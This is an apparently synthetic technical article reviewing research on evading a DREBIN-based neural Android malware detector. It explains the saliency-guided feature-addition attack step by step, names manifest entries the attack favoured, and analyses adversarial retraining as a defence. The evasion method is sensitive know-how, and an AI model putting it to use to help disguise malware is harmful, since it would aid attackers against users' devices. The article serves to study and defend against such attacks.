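# Adversarial retraining and defensive distillation of DREBIN neural networks against saliency-guided feature addition

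## The detector: a neural network that reads a list of app features

Much of the research on detecting Android malware uses machine learning, in which a program learns to tell harmful apps from harmless ones using thousands of labelled examples instead of rules written by an analyst. But a malware writer can study the detector and alter an app until it passes. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) tested how vulnerable neural networks are to this in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*. They trained networks to recognise malicious Android apps, fooled them by adding features to the apps, and then tried to harden them in three ways: retraining on the altered apps, distillation (training a second network on the output probabilities of the first), and reducing the number of features. A conference version, *Adversarial Examples for Malware Detection*,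 followed in 2017 at the ESORICS security symposium in Oslo. All of this work uses one dataset and one kind of network, and the gains from the defences mean little without the network's error rates on unaltered apps.

### From an app to a row of zeros and ones

DREBIN is both a detector and a dataset. In *Drebin*, Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) built a detector light enough to run on a phone and tested it on apps they had gathered between August 2010 and October 2012. They began with 131,611 apps, 96,150 of them from Google's store and the rest from Chinese and Russian markets, malware forums and similar sources. They sent every app to VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus scanners over a file, and labeled an app malicious if at least two of ten chosen scanners flagged it. They then removed adware as a borderline case, which left 129,013 apps, 123,453 of them benign and 5,560 (4.3%)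 malicious. The Drebin project sorts the malicious apps into 179 families. In *The Illusion of Success*, a replication study of Android malware detectors, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) still treat DREBIN as the starting point of the field.

The detector works from static features, meaning properties that a program can read from an app's files without running the app. Two parts of an Android app supply them. One is the manifest, a file named AndroidManifest.xml in which every developer must declare what the app contains and what it wants access to. The other is the compiled code. Arp and colleagues drew four classes of feature from each, and Grosse and colleagues counted the distinct features in every class:

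| Class | What it records | Read from | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware components | requests for the camera, GPS and so on | manifest | 4,513 |
| Requested permissions | for example, permission to send text messages | manifest | 3,812 |
| App components | the names of the app's screens, background services and other parts | manifest | 218,951 |
| Filtered intents | system messages the app listens for, such as the notice that the phone has restarted | manifest | 6,379 |
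| Restricted API calls | calls to functions that Android guards with a permission | code | 733 |
| Used permissions | the permissions that those calls require | code | 70 |
| Suspicious API calls | calls common in malware, such as reading the device's identity number | code | 315 |
| Network addresses | IP addresses, host names and URLs | code | 310,447 |

These counts add up to 545,220, which is 113 fewer than the total of 545,333 the paper uses everywhere else. The gap is too small to affect anything that follows.

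To represent apps in a form a learning algorithm can use, Arp and colleagues put all the distinct features into one list. Each app becomes a vector $X \in \{0,1\}^M$ with $M = 545{,}333$ positions, each holding a 1 if the app has that feature and a 0 otherwise. The vector records only whether a feature is present, so an app that sends one text message gets the same 1 as an app that sends a thousand. Arp and colleagues concede that code an app hides or downloads later may leave no mark in the vector.

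Nearly all the positions in each vector are zero. The average app has 48 features, about one in 11,000 of those on the list, and the middle half of apps have between 23 and 61. Malicious apps have somewhat more, with an average of 62 and the middle half between 35 and 83. The app with the most features has 9,661, and the malicious app with the most has 666.

Component names and network addresses, which are strings that the developer chooses, together make up 97% of the list. Daoudi, Allix and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Dive Inside DREBIN*, call such strings "id-features" and note that a developer can change them without changing what the app does. Id-features made up at least 88.9% of the features in the four datasets they examined. Their replication of the original detector still caught 93.3% of the malware in a set they had built to resemble DREBIN, and a selection of features about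 a thousand times smaller than the full list did about as well. Researchers who use these features today usually trim them first. The detector in *DRMD* (2025) keeps the 10,000 most informative, and the experiments in *ADAPT* (2025) use 16,978 features of the same eight kinds, from apps of 2019 to 2021. Grosse and colleagues gave their main networks the full list.

### The network

The original DREBIN detector is a linear support vector machine, which amounts to a weighted checklist. Training gives each feature $s$ a weight $w_s$, and the detector adds up the weights of the features that an app has:

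$$f(x) = \sum_{s \in x} w_s$$

If the sum exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the app. In one family of malware that sends expensive text messages, the permission to send messages contributed 0.84 to the sum and a call to a message-sending function contributed 1.12.

Grosse and colleagues knew of no public neural network that detected malware from static features, so they trained their own to attack. It is a feed-forward network, the simplest kind, in which numbers pass through a series of layers from input to output. They decided against convolutional networks, which rely on the spatial regularity of images, and recurrent networks, which rely on order, because a list of app features has no spatial regularity or meaningful order.

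Like the support vector machine, each unit in the first hidden layer adds the weights of the features present, plus a constant. It then applies the rectifier, $\max(0, x)$, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero (a unit of this type is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU). The next layer repeats these steps on the first layer's outputs. This lets the network respond to combinations of features, which a single weighted sum cannot do. The baseline network has two hidden layers of 200 units each, chosen after trials with one to four hidden layers and 10 to 300 units per layer.

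That baseline has about 109 million weights, almost all of them between the input list and the first layer, and at most 129,013 apps to learn them from, so it can easily memorise its training data. Training therefore used 50% dropout, in which the network ignores the output of half the units in each hidden layer.

The last layer produces two raw scores, $z_0$ for benign and $z_1$ for malicious. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into two probabilities that add up to one:

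$$F_i(X) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_0} + e^{z_1}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j w_{j,i}\, h_j + b_i$$

Here $h_j$ is the output of unit $j$ in the last hidden layer, and the weights $w_{j,i}$ and constants $b_i$ are learned in training. If the benign logit is 1 and the malicious logit is 3, the probability of malware is $e^3/(e^1+e^3)$, or about 0.88. The network predicts the class with the higher probability. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits, so an attacker can succeed by raising the benign logit or lowering the malicious one.

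Training used batches of 1,000 apps. A batch drawn at random would hold about 43 malicious apps, and a network trained on such batches could do well in training by classifying nearly everything as benign. So the authors fixed the share of malware in each batch, the malware ratio, at values from 0.1 to 0.5, and trained long enough for every malicious app to appear at least once. At a ratio of 0.3, a batch holds 300 malicious apps, and one pass through all the malware takes 19 batches. Those batches contain only 13,300 benign apps, roughly a tenth of those available. The authors chose the remaining training settings from experience and expected that a systematic search would improve the results considerably.

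### Error rates before any attack

Two numbers describe a detector's ordinary mistakes. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of malware that the detector classifies as benign, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign apps that it classifies as malware. The baseline network's results, with the original detector for comparison, were these:

| Detector | Malware ratio | Accuracy | FNR | FPR |
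|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 200 units | 0.1 | 98.92% | 17.18% | 0.32% |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0.2 | 98.38% | 8.74% | 1.29% |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0.3 | 98.35% | 9.73% | 1.29% |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0.4 | 96.6% | 8.13% | 3.19% |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0.5 | 95.93% | 6.37% | 3.96% |
| Original DREBIN (Arp and colleagues) | – | – | 6.1% | 1% |

At ratio 0.3, an FNR of 9.73% applied to the whole dataset means that the network catches 5,019 of the 5,560 malicious apps and misses 541. An FPR of 1.29% across 123,453 benign apps produces about 1,590 false alarms, so roughly a quarter of the apps that the network flags are harmless. At ratio 0.5, the misses fall to about 354, but the false alarms rise to nearly 4,900, and almost half of all flagged apps are harmless.

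The false negative rate (FNR) and false positive rate (FPR) are more informative than accuracy here. A program that classified every app as benign would catch no malware but still be right 95.7% of the time on this dataset, only a quarter of a point below the network's accuracy at ratio 0.5.

Grosse and colleagues credit the baseline with about 98% accuracy, 7% false negatives and 3.3% false positives. No single row of their results has that combination, and their claim that the network matches the state of the art is a little generous. The network raises four times as many false alarms as Arp and colleagues' original detector when it misses about as much malware, and it misses 50% more malware when its false alarms come close to the original's. The comparison is also loose, because Arp and colleagues averaged over ten random splits and tested on a third of the apps, which they held out from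 training. Grosse and colleagues state no equivalent procedure. The extra false alarms would matter on a real phone. Arp and colleagues cite a market survey that found 41 apps on the average American smartphone in 2012, and at a false positive rate of 3.96%, the network would raise one or two false alarms on a phone with 41 harmless apps.

Extra depth did not help. At ratio 0.4, a network with a single hidden layer of 200 units beat the two-layer baseline on all three measures (97.83% accuracy, 8.06% FNR, 1.86% FPR), and a network with four layers missed 13.08% of the malware. Performance showed no clear trend with the number of units either. The baseline also seems to have been undertrained. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, rebuilt the two-layer network at ratio 0.3 and, with no tuning,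 got an FNR of 6.29% and an FPR of 0.21%, or about 350 misses and 260 false alarms, against 541 and 1,590 in the original.

Possible labeling errors and duplicate apps in the dataset make all these numbers less certain. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (2020) rechecked DREBIN apps with VirusTotal, then dropped 12,496 of the apps labeled benign and kept 42,333. If some of the dropped apps were malicious, some "false alarms" were correct detections. Duplicates can instead make detectors look better than they are. *The duplication issue within the Drebin dataset* (Irolla and Dey, 2018) found that about half the samples it examined have at least one near-copy in the set with an identical sequence of instructions, so the test data can include apps nearly identical to those used in training. In *On Impact of Semantically Similar Apps in Android Malware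 Datasets* (2021), removing exact duplicates lowered the detection rate from 0.95 to 0.91 for models that used API calls and from 0.94 to 0.90 for models that used permissions. These drops are comparable to the gap between the detectors in the table.

### From altered images to altered apps

The attack on this network depends on its gradient, a list of slopes that give how fast a function's output would rise or fall if each input alone moved slightly. Training uses the slope of the network's error with respect to each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and compute the slope of the output with respect to each input, to find the input changes that would most affect the verdict. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a tiny network that has two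 inputs between 0 and 1 and learns the logical AND of their rounded values. The slope is steep along the boundary between the two answers, where a small change to one input can flip the result.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They changed photographs by amounts too small to see and got a network to label every one an ostrich. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, about half were still classified correctly. When they instead used much fainter distortions computed against a particular network, that network classified none correctly.

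An attacker needs knowledge of the network to compute such a change directly. Papernot and colleagues rank attackers by what they know, from those with the training data and the full model down to those who have only seen some inputs and outputs. Their own method needs the network's structure and trained weights, but not the training data. An attack that uses full knowledge of the weights, like the one on the malware detector, is called a white-box attack. On images of handwritten digits, Papernot and colleagues' method produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer 97% of the time, changing 4.02% of the pixels on average.

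It was an open question whether this would carry over to malware. Grosse and colleagues took it up because malware detection is a security task, where a successful evasion does more harm than a mislabelled digit. The problem is harder than with images for two reasons. First, an app either requests a permission or does not, so every change is a full jump from 0 to 1, and the slope at 0 may poorly predict what happens at 1. With an image, the attacker can darken a pixel slightly, and over such small steps the slope stays a good guide. Second, an altered malicious app has to keep working, and removing a feature could break it, whereas an altered image only has to look the same to a person. Grosse and colleagues therefore allowed the attack only to add features, and only features from the manifest, where an extra entry does not interfere with the code. By their counts, this leaves 233,655 positions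 in the vector open to the attacker, about 43% of the list, minus the few dozen that the app already fills.

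## How the attack chooses which features to add

The attack starts with a malicious app that the network detects and changes zeros to ones in its feature vector until the network classifies the app as benign. Grosse and colleagues did not consider attacks that make a harmless app look malicious, because they assumed that an app's own author alters it, and an honest author gains nothing from having an app flagged. The attacker can choose from more than 233,000 manifest features but may add at most 20, so the difficulty is ranking them.

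### The algorithm

The ranking comes from the gradient of $F_0$, the network's probability that the app is benign. The attack computes one slope, $\partial F_0/\partial X_j$, for each feature $X_j$. The attack needs the app's vector, the network with its weights, the budget $k$, and a set $I$ of features that the attacker may add. It then runs a loop:

1. If the network classifies the current vector as benign, or the attack has already added $k$ features, stop.
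2. Compute the slope for every feature at the current vector.
3. Among the features in $I$ that the vector lacks, find the one with the largest slope.
4. If that slope is zero or negative, give up, because no permitted addition looks helpful.
5. Otherwise set that feature to 1 and go back to step 1.

Step 4 of the published pseudocode mistakenly compares the feature's position in the list with zero. Positions are numbered from 1, so that test could never end the loop. Grosse and colleagues must have meant to compare the slope with zero.

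The slope takes a simple form because the two probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, $d = z_1 - z_0$:

$$F_0 = \frac{1}{1+e^{d}}, \qquad \frac{\partial F_0}{\partial X_j} = -F_0 F_1 \frac{\partial d}{\partial X_j}$$

The factor $F_0F_1$ is the same for every feature, so the order of the features depends only on how fast each one would shrink the gap. In the two-layer network, that speed is a sum over all the paths from the feature to the output:

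$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial X_j} = \sum_{p \in A_1} \sum_{q \in A_2} w_{j,p}\, u_{p,q}\, (v_{q,1} - v_{q,0})$$

Here $w_{j,p}$ is the weight from feature $j$ to unit $p$ in the first hidden layer, $u_{p,q}$ is the weight from unit $p$ to unit $q$ in the second, and $v_{q,1}$ and $v_{q,0}$ are the weights from unit $q$ to the malicious and benign logits. The sets $A_1$ and $A_2$ contain only the active units, those whose sum is above zero. An inactive unit still outputs zero after a tiny change in the input, so it adds nothing to the slope. Adding a feature can switch units on or off, which changes the slopes of the remaining features, so the attack recomputes the gradient after every addition. With a budget of 20, it needs at most 20 gradient computations per app.

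### A worked example

Suppose the logit gap for a malicious app is 3.0, and the app lacks four manifest features that would change the gap by −1.4, −0.9, −0.6 and −0.5. Suppose also that these weights stay fixed whatever else the app contains, which is not true of the real network. The attack adds the features in order of size:

| Features added | Weight of the latest one | Logit gap | Probability of malware |
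|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3.0 | 0.953 |
| 1 | −1.4 | 1.6 | 0.832 |
| 2 | −0.9 | 0.7 | 0.668 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.525 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.401 |

The network's classification changes from malware to benign at the fourth addition. If the attack had been limited to three additions, it would have failed, although it would have cut the predicted probability of malware almost in half.

The gradient poorly predicts how much each added feature raises the benign probability. At the start, $F_0F_1$ is about 0.045, so the slope predicts a rise of 0.063 from the first feature. The actual rise is 0.121, because the probability curve steepens as the gap closes. For the same reason, the third feature raises the probability more than the first, despite having less than half its weight. The gradient still ranks the features correctly, and with fixed weights no better choice exists. The three largest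 weights add up to 2.9, so no three features could close a gap of 3.0.

The attack stops as soon as the app's classification changes, which leaves the altered app only 0.4 past the decision boundary. A modest change to the weights, such as one caused by retraining, could move the app back across it.

### What changed from the attack on images

Papernot and colleagues built the original attack for a network that sorts handwritten digits into ten classes. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer $t$ must raise the score of $t$ and hold down the other nine. Their adversarial saliency map gives each pixel $i$ a value that combines the two aims:

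$$S(X,t)[i] = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial X_i} < 0 \text{ or } \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial X_i} > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial X_i} \left| \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial X_i} \right| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In a saliency map for images, a pixel gets a value above zero only if brightening it raises the target class's score and lowers the total of the others. A malware detector has two classes whose probabilities add up to one, so any rise in $F_0$ lowers $F_1$ by the same amount. The two conditions are therefore equivalent, and a feature's value in the map is the square of the slope of $F_0$ with respect to that feature. Squaring positive numbers does not change their order, so Grosse and colleagues could skip the map and choose the feature with the largest slope.

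Papernot and colleagues computed their slopes from the ten raw scores before the softmax, because the softmax produced extreme slopes that made the map less accurate. Grosse and colleagues wrote their algorithm in terms of the probabilities, which makes the test for a useful feature looser. On raw scores, a feature would have to raise the benign logit and lower the malicious one, but on probabilities it can also qualify by raising both, provided the benign one rises more. However, $F_0F_1$ shrinks towards zero when the network assigns nearly all the probability to one class. If the slopes all round to zero as a result, the attack stops at step 4 even though useful features exist.

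The image attack also changed pixels in pairs. Papernot and colleagues found that very few single pixels met both conditions, but that one pixel could offset another's failure to meet a condition. In their example, one pixel has a target slope of 5 but raises the other classes by 0.1, and a second has a target slope of −0.5 but lowers the others by 6. Each fails alone, but together they have a target slope of 4.5 and lower the others by 5.9. The malware attack doesn't need pairs, since a single positive slope is enough. Searching pairs would also take much more computation here, because there are about 27 billion pairs of manifest features, compared with about 307,000 pairs of pixels in a digit image.

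Changing a feature from 0 to 1 in a single step was less new than Grosse and colleagues suggested. In their experiments on digits, Papernot and colleagues also raised each chosen pixel straight to its maximum, because smaller steps meant changing more pixels, and their attack succeeded 97% of the time. The malware attack's lower success is therefore probably due more to the ban on most kinds of change than to the binary input.

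On images, Papernot and colleagues could darken pixels instead of brightening them, though this worked only 64.7% of the time. Their cap was also much looser, at 14.5% of the 784 pixels, and successful attacks altered 32 pixels on average.

### The limits on what the attacker may add

The set $I$ contains the four manifest classes of feature. The conference version adds the condition that the attacker must be able to add each feature with only one line. This matters because features can depend on one another. In the DREBIN list, for instance, a new call to a guarded function can switch on both the feature for the call and the feature for the permission it requires. The slope of one feature would then give a wrong estimate of the change's effect, and the attacker would have to consider the slopes of all the affected features. The conference version describes how such a search might work but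 leaves it to future work.

These limits weaken the attack. If the app in the worked example also lacked a code feature with a weight of −2.0, an unrestricted attacker would add that feature first and the −1.4 feature second, reaching a gap of −0.4 in two steps instead of four.

Grosse and colleagues capped the sum of the changes, which equals the number of features added because each change has size exactly 1. Researchers working on images often cap the largest change to any single pixel, but here that cap would either forbid all changes or place no limit on them.

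They set the cap at $k = 20$ because an app of average size would then stay within the "two main quartiles" of the dataset, meaning the middle half of apps by feature count. This is true if malware is compared only with other malware, since the average malicious app would go from 62 features to 82, just under the upper edge of 83. In the dataset as a whole, the average app would go from 48 features to 68, above the upper edge of 61, and the average malicious app is above that edge before any features are added.

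The argument also concerns only how conspicuous the altered app is. If extra manifest lines really are harmless, the malware still works with 30 added entries. The detector also does not penalise an app merely for being large. An attacker who accepts an unusually long manifest can therefore exceed the cap, so the success rates at $k = 20$ are not an upper limit on what the method can do.

### How often the attack succeeded

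Grosse and colleagues measured success by the misclassification rate (MR), which is the share of malware detected before the attack that the network calls benign after it:

$$\text{MR} = \frac{\text{malware detected before the attack and missed after it}}{\text{malware detected before the attack}}$$

Malware that the network missed from the start does not count. They also reported the average distortion, the mean number of features added per app. For the network with two layers of 200 units, with no defence in place, the results were:

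| Malware ratio in training | Average distortion | MR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.99 | 78.28% |
| 0.2 | 13.43 | 63.49% |
| 0.3 | 14.52 | 63.08% |
| 0.4 | 14.84 | 64.01% |
| 0.5 | 13.47 | 69.35% |

The later defence experiments use the networks at ratios 0.3 to 0.5. If the misclassification rate at ratio 0.3 holds across the whole dataset, about 3,166 of the 5,019 malicious apps that the network detected would be classified as benign after the attack adds 14 or 15 features to each.

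Grosse and colleagues gave only one figure for average distortion, and it is unclear whether it includes failed attempts. Papernot and colleagues gave separate averages for all attempts and for successful ones. If Grosse and colleagues counted each failure as the full 20 features, the successful attacks at ratios 0.3 to 0.5 needed about 11 to 12 additions on average.

Results varied much more across the 35 networks that Grosse and colleagues attacked. The MR ranged from 35.31%, for a network with layers of 200 and 10 units at ratio 0.4, to 84.05%, for a network with two layers of 10 units at ratio 0.5. Changing only the training mix, to ratio 0.4, lowered the second design's MR by 28 points to 55.88%. Grosse and colleagues found no rule linking a network's shape to its resistance. Excluding what they call corner cases, they put the range at about 60% to 80%.

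The three networks that resisted the attack best, with MRs between 35% and 41%, wrongly flagged 5.8% to 6.9% of benign apps as malicious, compared with 1.29% for the 200-by-200 network at ratio 0.3. Their tendency to call apps malicious may explain part of their resistance, since it would make them harder to push towards "benign". It cannot explain all of it, because the most easily fooled network also had a high false positive rate, at 5.11%.

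Grosse and colleagues also concluded that a higher malware ratio generally lowers the MR. Their results only partly support this. Of the eight network shapes they attacked at both 0.3 and 0.4, seven had a lower MR at 0.4. Of the nine they attacked at both 0.4 and 0.5, six had a higher MR at 0.5, including the 200-by-200 network. They reported one figure per configuration, with no spread over repeated training runs, so differences of a percentage point or two may be chance. The same caution applies to the defences, some of which changed the MR by no more than that.

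### Eighty-nine features did all the work

The conference version reports which features the attack chose, and there were only 89 across all the altered apps. The paper gives this as 0.0004% of the manifest features, but 89 out of about 233,700 is 0.038%. The percent sign seems to be a mistake, since the plain fraction is about 0.0004.

The attack used the 89 features unevenly, adding about a quarter of them to more than 1,000 apps each. It added permissions most often, in roughly 30% to 45% of cases, followed by intents and activities (an app's screens) at 10% to 20%. At ratio 0.3, it added the default category for intents to 86.4% of the malicious apps. At ratios 0.4 and 0.5, the most common addition was the permission to change audio settings, which it added to 82.7% and 87% of them, respectively.

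These entries have almost no bearing on whether an app is harmful. They probably influence the network because they were more common among the benign apps in the training data, so it learned to treat them as evidence that an app is benign. This works well on unaltered apps but fails against an attacker, because anyone can add such an entry to any app.

This concentration helps a defender somewhat, because apps altered by this attack look alike. A modest sample of them shows most of what the attack does, and a network that learned to disregard a few dozen features would stop many of them. However, the 89 features are not the only ones that could work, since the attack always adds the feature with the largest gradient and leaves the next best unused. If a defender deletes the 89 or trains the network to ignore them, the attack will choose others from the more than 233,500 manifest features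 that remain. Flagging every app that contains the 89 features would not work either, since ordinary apps use them too.

A more thorough fix would ensure that adding a feature never lowers the malware score, which Kouzemtchenko tried to achieve with non-negative weights. The attack would then find no positive slope and stop at its first step.

Later work on other detectors also found that changing a few manifest entries can be enough to evade detection. *GBKPA and AuxShield Addressing Adversarial Robustness and Transferability in Android Malware Detection* (2024) tested 28 detectors, built with 14 learning algorithms from permissions and intents alone. An attacker with partial knowledge of the detector fooled them 77% of the time on average with five changes. Those detectors use far fewer kinds of feature than the DREBIN network, so each entry probably has more influence on the result, and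 the 77% is not directly comparable with the 63% to 69% here.

### What the search misses

At each step, the algorithm greedily adds the feature that looks best at that moment, and it never removes a feature it has added. Papernot and colleagues describe their version as a "best-first heuristic search without backtracking", and the malware version keeps that design.

As a result, the attack can overlook features that work only in combination. Suppose a hidden unit outputs $\max(0, a + b - 1.5)$ for two absent features $a$ and $b$, and the logit gap falls by 7 times that output. The sum inside is −1.5 with neither feature present and −0.5 with one, so in both cases the unit is off and both slopes are zero. With both present, the unit outputs 0.5 and the gap falls by 3.5, which is enough for the network to classify the app in the worked example as benign after two additions. The attack never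 tries the pair because neither feature has a positive slope.

The slope can mislead an attacker in a similar way on Papernot and colleagues' small network for the logical AND. It is small whenever either input is near 0, so an attacker at (1, 0) expects little gain from raising the second input, although raising it to 1 changes the answer. Absent app features also start at 0.

A feature with a promising slope at 0 can also raise the malware score when it is set to 1, if the jump switches on units that increase the score. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The algorithm does not check whether an addition helped, so a bad choice permanently uses up one of the 20 allowed additions.

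For both reasons, malware that stays detected after this attack might still evade detection under a stronger one. At ratio 0.3, nearly 37% of the detected malware stayed detected, but a search that tried combinations or removed badly chosen features might have disguised some of those apps with the same budget and manifest features. Grosse and colleagues did not run a stronger search for comparison, so the number of such apps is unknown.

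The attack also needs the network's weights, which a real malware author would rarely have. Grosse and colleagues point to a known workaround, in which an attacker queries a detector, trains a substitute network on its outputs and attacks the substitute, but they did not test it on their own detector.

The attack changes only feature vectors, and neither version of the study reports rebuilding or running an altered app. The claim that the malware would still work rests on the argument that extra manifest lines do not interfere with the code. Turning a vector back into an app is a research problem known as the inverse feature-mapping problem, because the vector leaves out most of what an app contains and many different apps share the same one. The MR therefore measures how often vectors changed class. The rate for working apps could be lower if some additions proved impractical, or higher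 if an attacker found safe ways to add code features as well.

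## Retraining the network on altered malware

Adversarial retraining tries to move the altered apps back across the decision boundary by training the finished network a little longer on them, with their true label, malware. Szegedy and colleagues proposed the method for images, and Grosse and colleagues applied it to the malware detector in three steps:

1. Train the network on the original benign and malicious apps.
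2. Run the feature-addition attack against the trained network and collect the altered apps.
3. Continue training the same network, with the altered apps as additional malware.

They hoped this would help the network generalise to apps outside its training set and so react less to small changes in its input.

### A single extra batch

Grosse and colleagues retrained the networks with two layers of 200 units at malware ratios 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, using 20, 100 or 250 altered apps each time. They mixed the altered apps with benign ones at each network's own ratio, and then trained for "one more epoch on one training batch", an epoch being one pass through the training data. With 100 altered apps at ratio 0.3, the batch holds 100/0.3, or about 333 apps, of which 233 are benign. The other settings work out as follows:

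| Altered apps | Benign apps at ratio 0.3 | Benign apps at ratio 0.4 | Benign apps at ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 47 | 30 | 20 |
| 100 | 233 | 150 | 100 |
| 250 | 583 | 375 | 250 |

Read literally, this means that the network's weights changed about once and that the batch contained no unaltered malware. Both points are inferences from a short description. The outline of the method includes "additional training epochs", which suggests more than one, and treats the altered apps as additional malware, so the original malware may also have been included. But the account of the experiment includes only altered and benign apps, one epoch and one batch. The original training at ratio 0.3 needed at least 19 batches of 1,000 apps, with ten epochs for each, so a single update would add very little training.

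The training rule shows what one such update can do. Suppose the network's error on an app is the usual one, $-\ln$ of the probability it gives the correct class. Let $y$ be 1 for malware and 0 for a benign app. The slope of the error with respect to the logit gap $d$ is then $F_1 - y$, and the update moves the weight from feature $j$ to first-layer unit $p$ by

$$\Delta w_{j,p} = -\eta \sum_{\text{apps in batch}} (F_1 - y)\, X_j\, \frac{\partial d}{\partial s_p}$$

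where $s_p$ is the sum inside unit $p$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Because of the factor $X_j$, a feature's weights change only if some app in the batch has that feature. The 333 apps in the example have fewer than 19,000 features between them, even if no two apps share one. For more than 96% of the list, the first-layer weights stay exactly as they were.

The factor $F_1 - y$ determines how strongly each app affects the update. An altered app with a malware probability of 0.40 pushes the network's output towards "malware" with a weight of 0.60, while a benign app with a malware probability of 0.02 pushes it towards "benign" with a weight of only 0.02. If these values are typical, the weights add up to 60 for the 100 altered apps and less than 5 for the 233 benign apps. The update therefore mostly raises the malware score of the features in the altered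 apps, including their original ones. Because every altered app keeps all its original features, the lack of unaltered malware is also less serious than it sounds.

### The attack on the retrained networks

Grosse and colleagues then ran the attack afresh on each retrained network, using its new weights. This was the right test, because replaying the old altered apps would have shown only whether the network now recognised those particular apps. Their text gives some of the misclassification rates (MRs) as numbers and describes others only by direction:

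| Malware ratio | Before retraining | 20 altered apps | 100 altered apps | 250 altered apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 73% | lower | 67% | 79% |
| 0.4 | – | lower | lower | 79% |
| 0.5 | 69% | about the same | about the same | 68% |

At ratios 0.3 and 0.4, the attack also needed to add more features on average after retraining with 20 or 100 altered apps. The 73% in the first row is ten points higher than the MR of the same design in the undefended tests, so the gain measured against it is harder to interpret.

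The best result reported with numbers is a six-point drop in MR, after which two-thirds of the detected malware still evaded the network. If the network detected 5,019 malicious apps, as it did at ratio 0.3 before any defence, retraining with 100 examples would have let it catch about 300 more of them after alteration, and retraining with 250 would have let it catch about 300 fewer. Simple memorisation can't explain a gain that large, because even if the network had learned to catch altered versions of all 100 apps behind the retraining examples, an MR measured on all the detected malware would have fallen by only two points.

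Grosse and colleagues conclude that retraining reduced the MR consistently "across different networks". Retraining lowered the MR in five of the nine settings, in one of them by a single point, left it about the same in two and raised it in two. The retrained networks also shared one design and differed only in which of three malware ratios they were trained on.

They plotted the false negative rates of the retrained networks but did not discuss them, and they reported no false positive rates for these networks. The missing false positive rates are the more serious omission, because an update that mostly raises malware scores should cause more false alarms as well as make the network harder to push towards "benign". Without those rates, we cannot tell how much of the six points came from the network simply becoming more likely to call any app malicious.

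### Why the attacker can switch to other features

In the worked example of the attack, adding four features worth −1.4, −0.9, −0.6 and −0.5 closed a logit gap of 3.0. If retraining halved the effect of all four, the same altered app would have a gap of 3.0 − 1.7 = 1.3, and the network would detect it with a malware probability of 0.79.

Now suppose that the app also lacks ten other manifest features, each of which would change the gap by −0.4. The first attack never reached them because it had better options, so they were missing from the altered app and retraining on that app left their weights alone. When the attacker runs the attack again on the retrained network, it goes like this:

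| Features added | Effect of the latest one | Logit gap | Probability of malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3.0 | 0.953 |
| 1 | −0.7 | 2.3 | 0.909 |
| 2 | −0.45 | 1.85 | 0.864 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 1.45 | 0.810 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 1.05 | 0.741 |
| 5 | −0.4 | 0.65 | 0.657 |
| 6 | −0.4 | 0.25 | 0.562 |
| 7 | −0.4 | −0.15 | 0.463 |

The attack now needs seven additions instead of four, still far below the budget of 20. Even if retraining had completely removed the effect of the first four features, adding eight of the −0.4 features would have closed the gap, only one more addition than now. With a gap of 3.0, the app is safe only if the 20 missing features most useful to the attacker would reduce it by less than 0.15 each on average.

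The results at ratios 0.3 and 0.4 with 20 or 100 examples are consistent with this. The attack had to add more features, and the MR fell by a few points, presumably because some apps that had needed nearly 20 additions before retraining now needed more than 20. A higher average distortion means more work for the attacker, but only a little more when each addition is a line in the manifest.

Halving the weights can also cause false alarms on harmless apps, which probably have these features more often than malware does. A harmless app with the first feature and a gap of −0.5 would see its gap rise to +0.2 after retraining and be classified as malware.

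### Did too many examples cause overfitting?

The jump to 79% is surprising because more training data of the right kind should not make a network easier to fool than it was at the start. Grosse and colleagues think the network probably overfitted when trained on too many altered apps, learning their particular style of alteration instead of a more general rule.

There are several reasons to doubt this. They tested the retrained network with the same attack that produced the training examples, so a network that had overfitted to that attack's style should have done well. At worst, the attacker would have switched to other features, as in the worked example, and the MR would have drifted back up to 73%. It reached 79%, so the network must have become weaker somewhere else. Overfitting should also be worst at ratio 0.5, where altered apps make up half the batch, their largest share, but that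 was the only ratio at which 250 examples did no harm. And if retraining was a single update, the network had very little opportunity to overfit, since overfitting usually takes many passes over the same data.

Alternatively, one lopsided batch may have moved the decision boundary. The pull calculation above suggests this happened to some extent, since the update raises malware scores fairly broadly. This explains the gains with 20 and 100 examples well, but the losses less clearly, because a network with higher malware scores should be harder to fool.

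Such a shift could raise the MR in one way without making any app easier to disguise. If the network caught more malware, the MR would include the newly caught apps, which would lie close to the boundary and be easy to push back across it. Suppose the network originally missed 541 of the 5,560 malicious apps and the attack fooled it on 73% of the remaining 5,019, or 3,664 apps. If retraining caught all 541 and the attack then disguised every one of them, the MR would be 4,205 out of 5,560, or 75.6%. That is well below 79%, so the retrained network must have been weaker on some apps that the original network had already detected.

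The same way of counting could also produce a false gain if retraining made the network miss more unaltered malware and so removed the easiest targets from the count. For this effect alone to lower the MR from 73% to 67%, the network would have to stop detecting about 910 apps, which would raise its false negative rate from under 10% to about 26%. Grosse and colleagues would probably have mentioned a rise that large.

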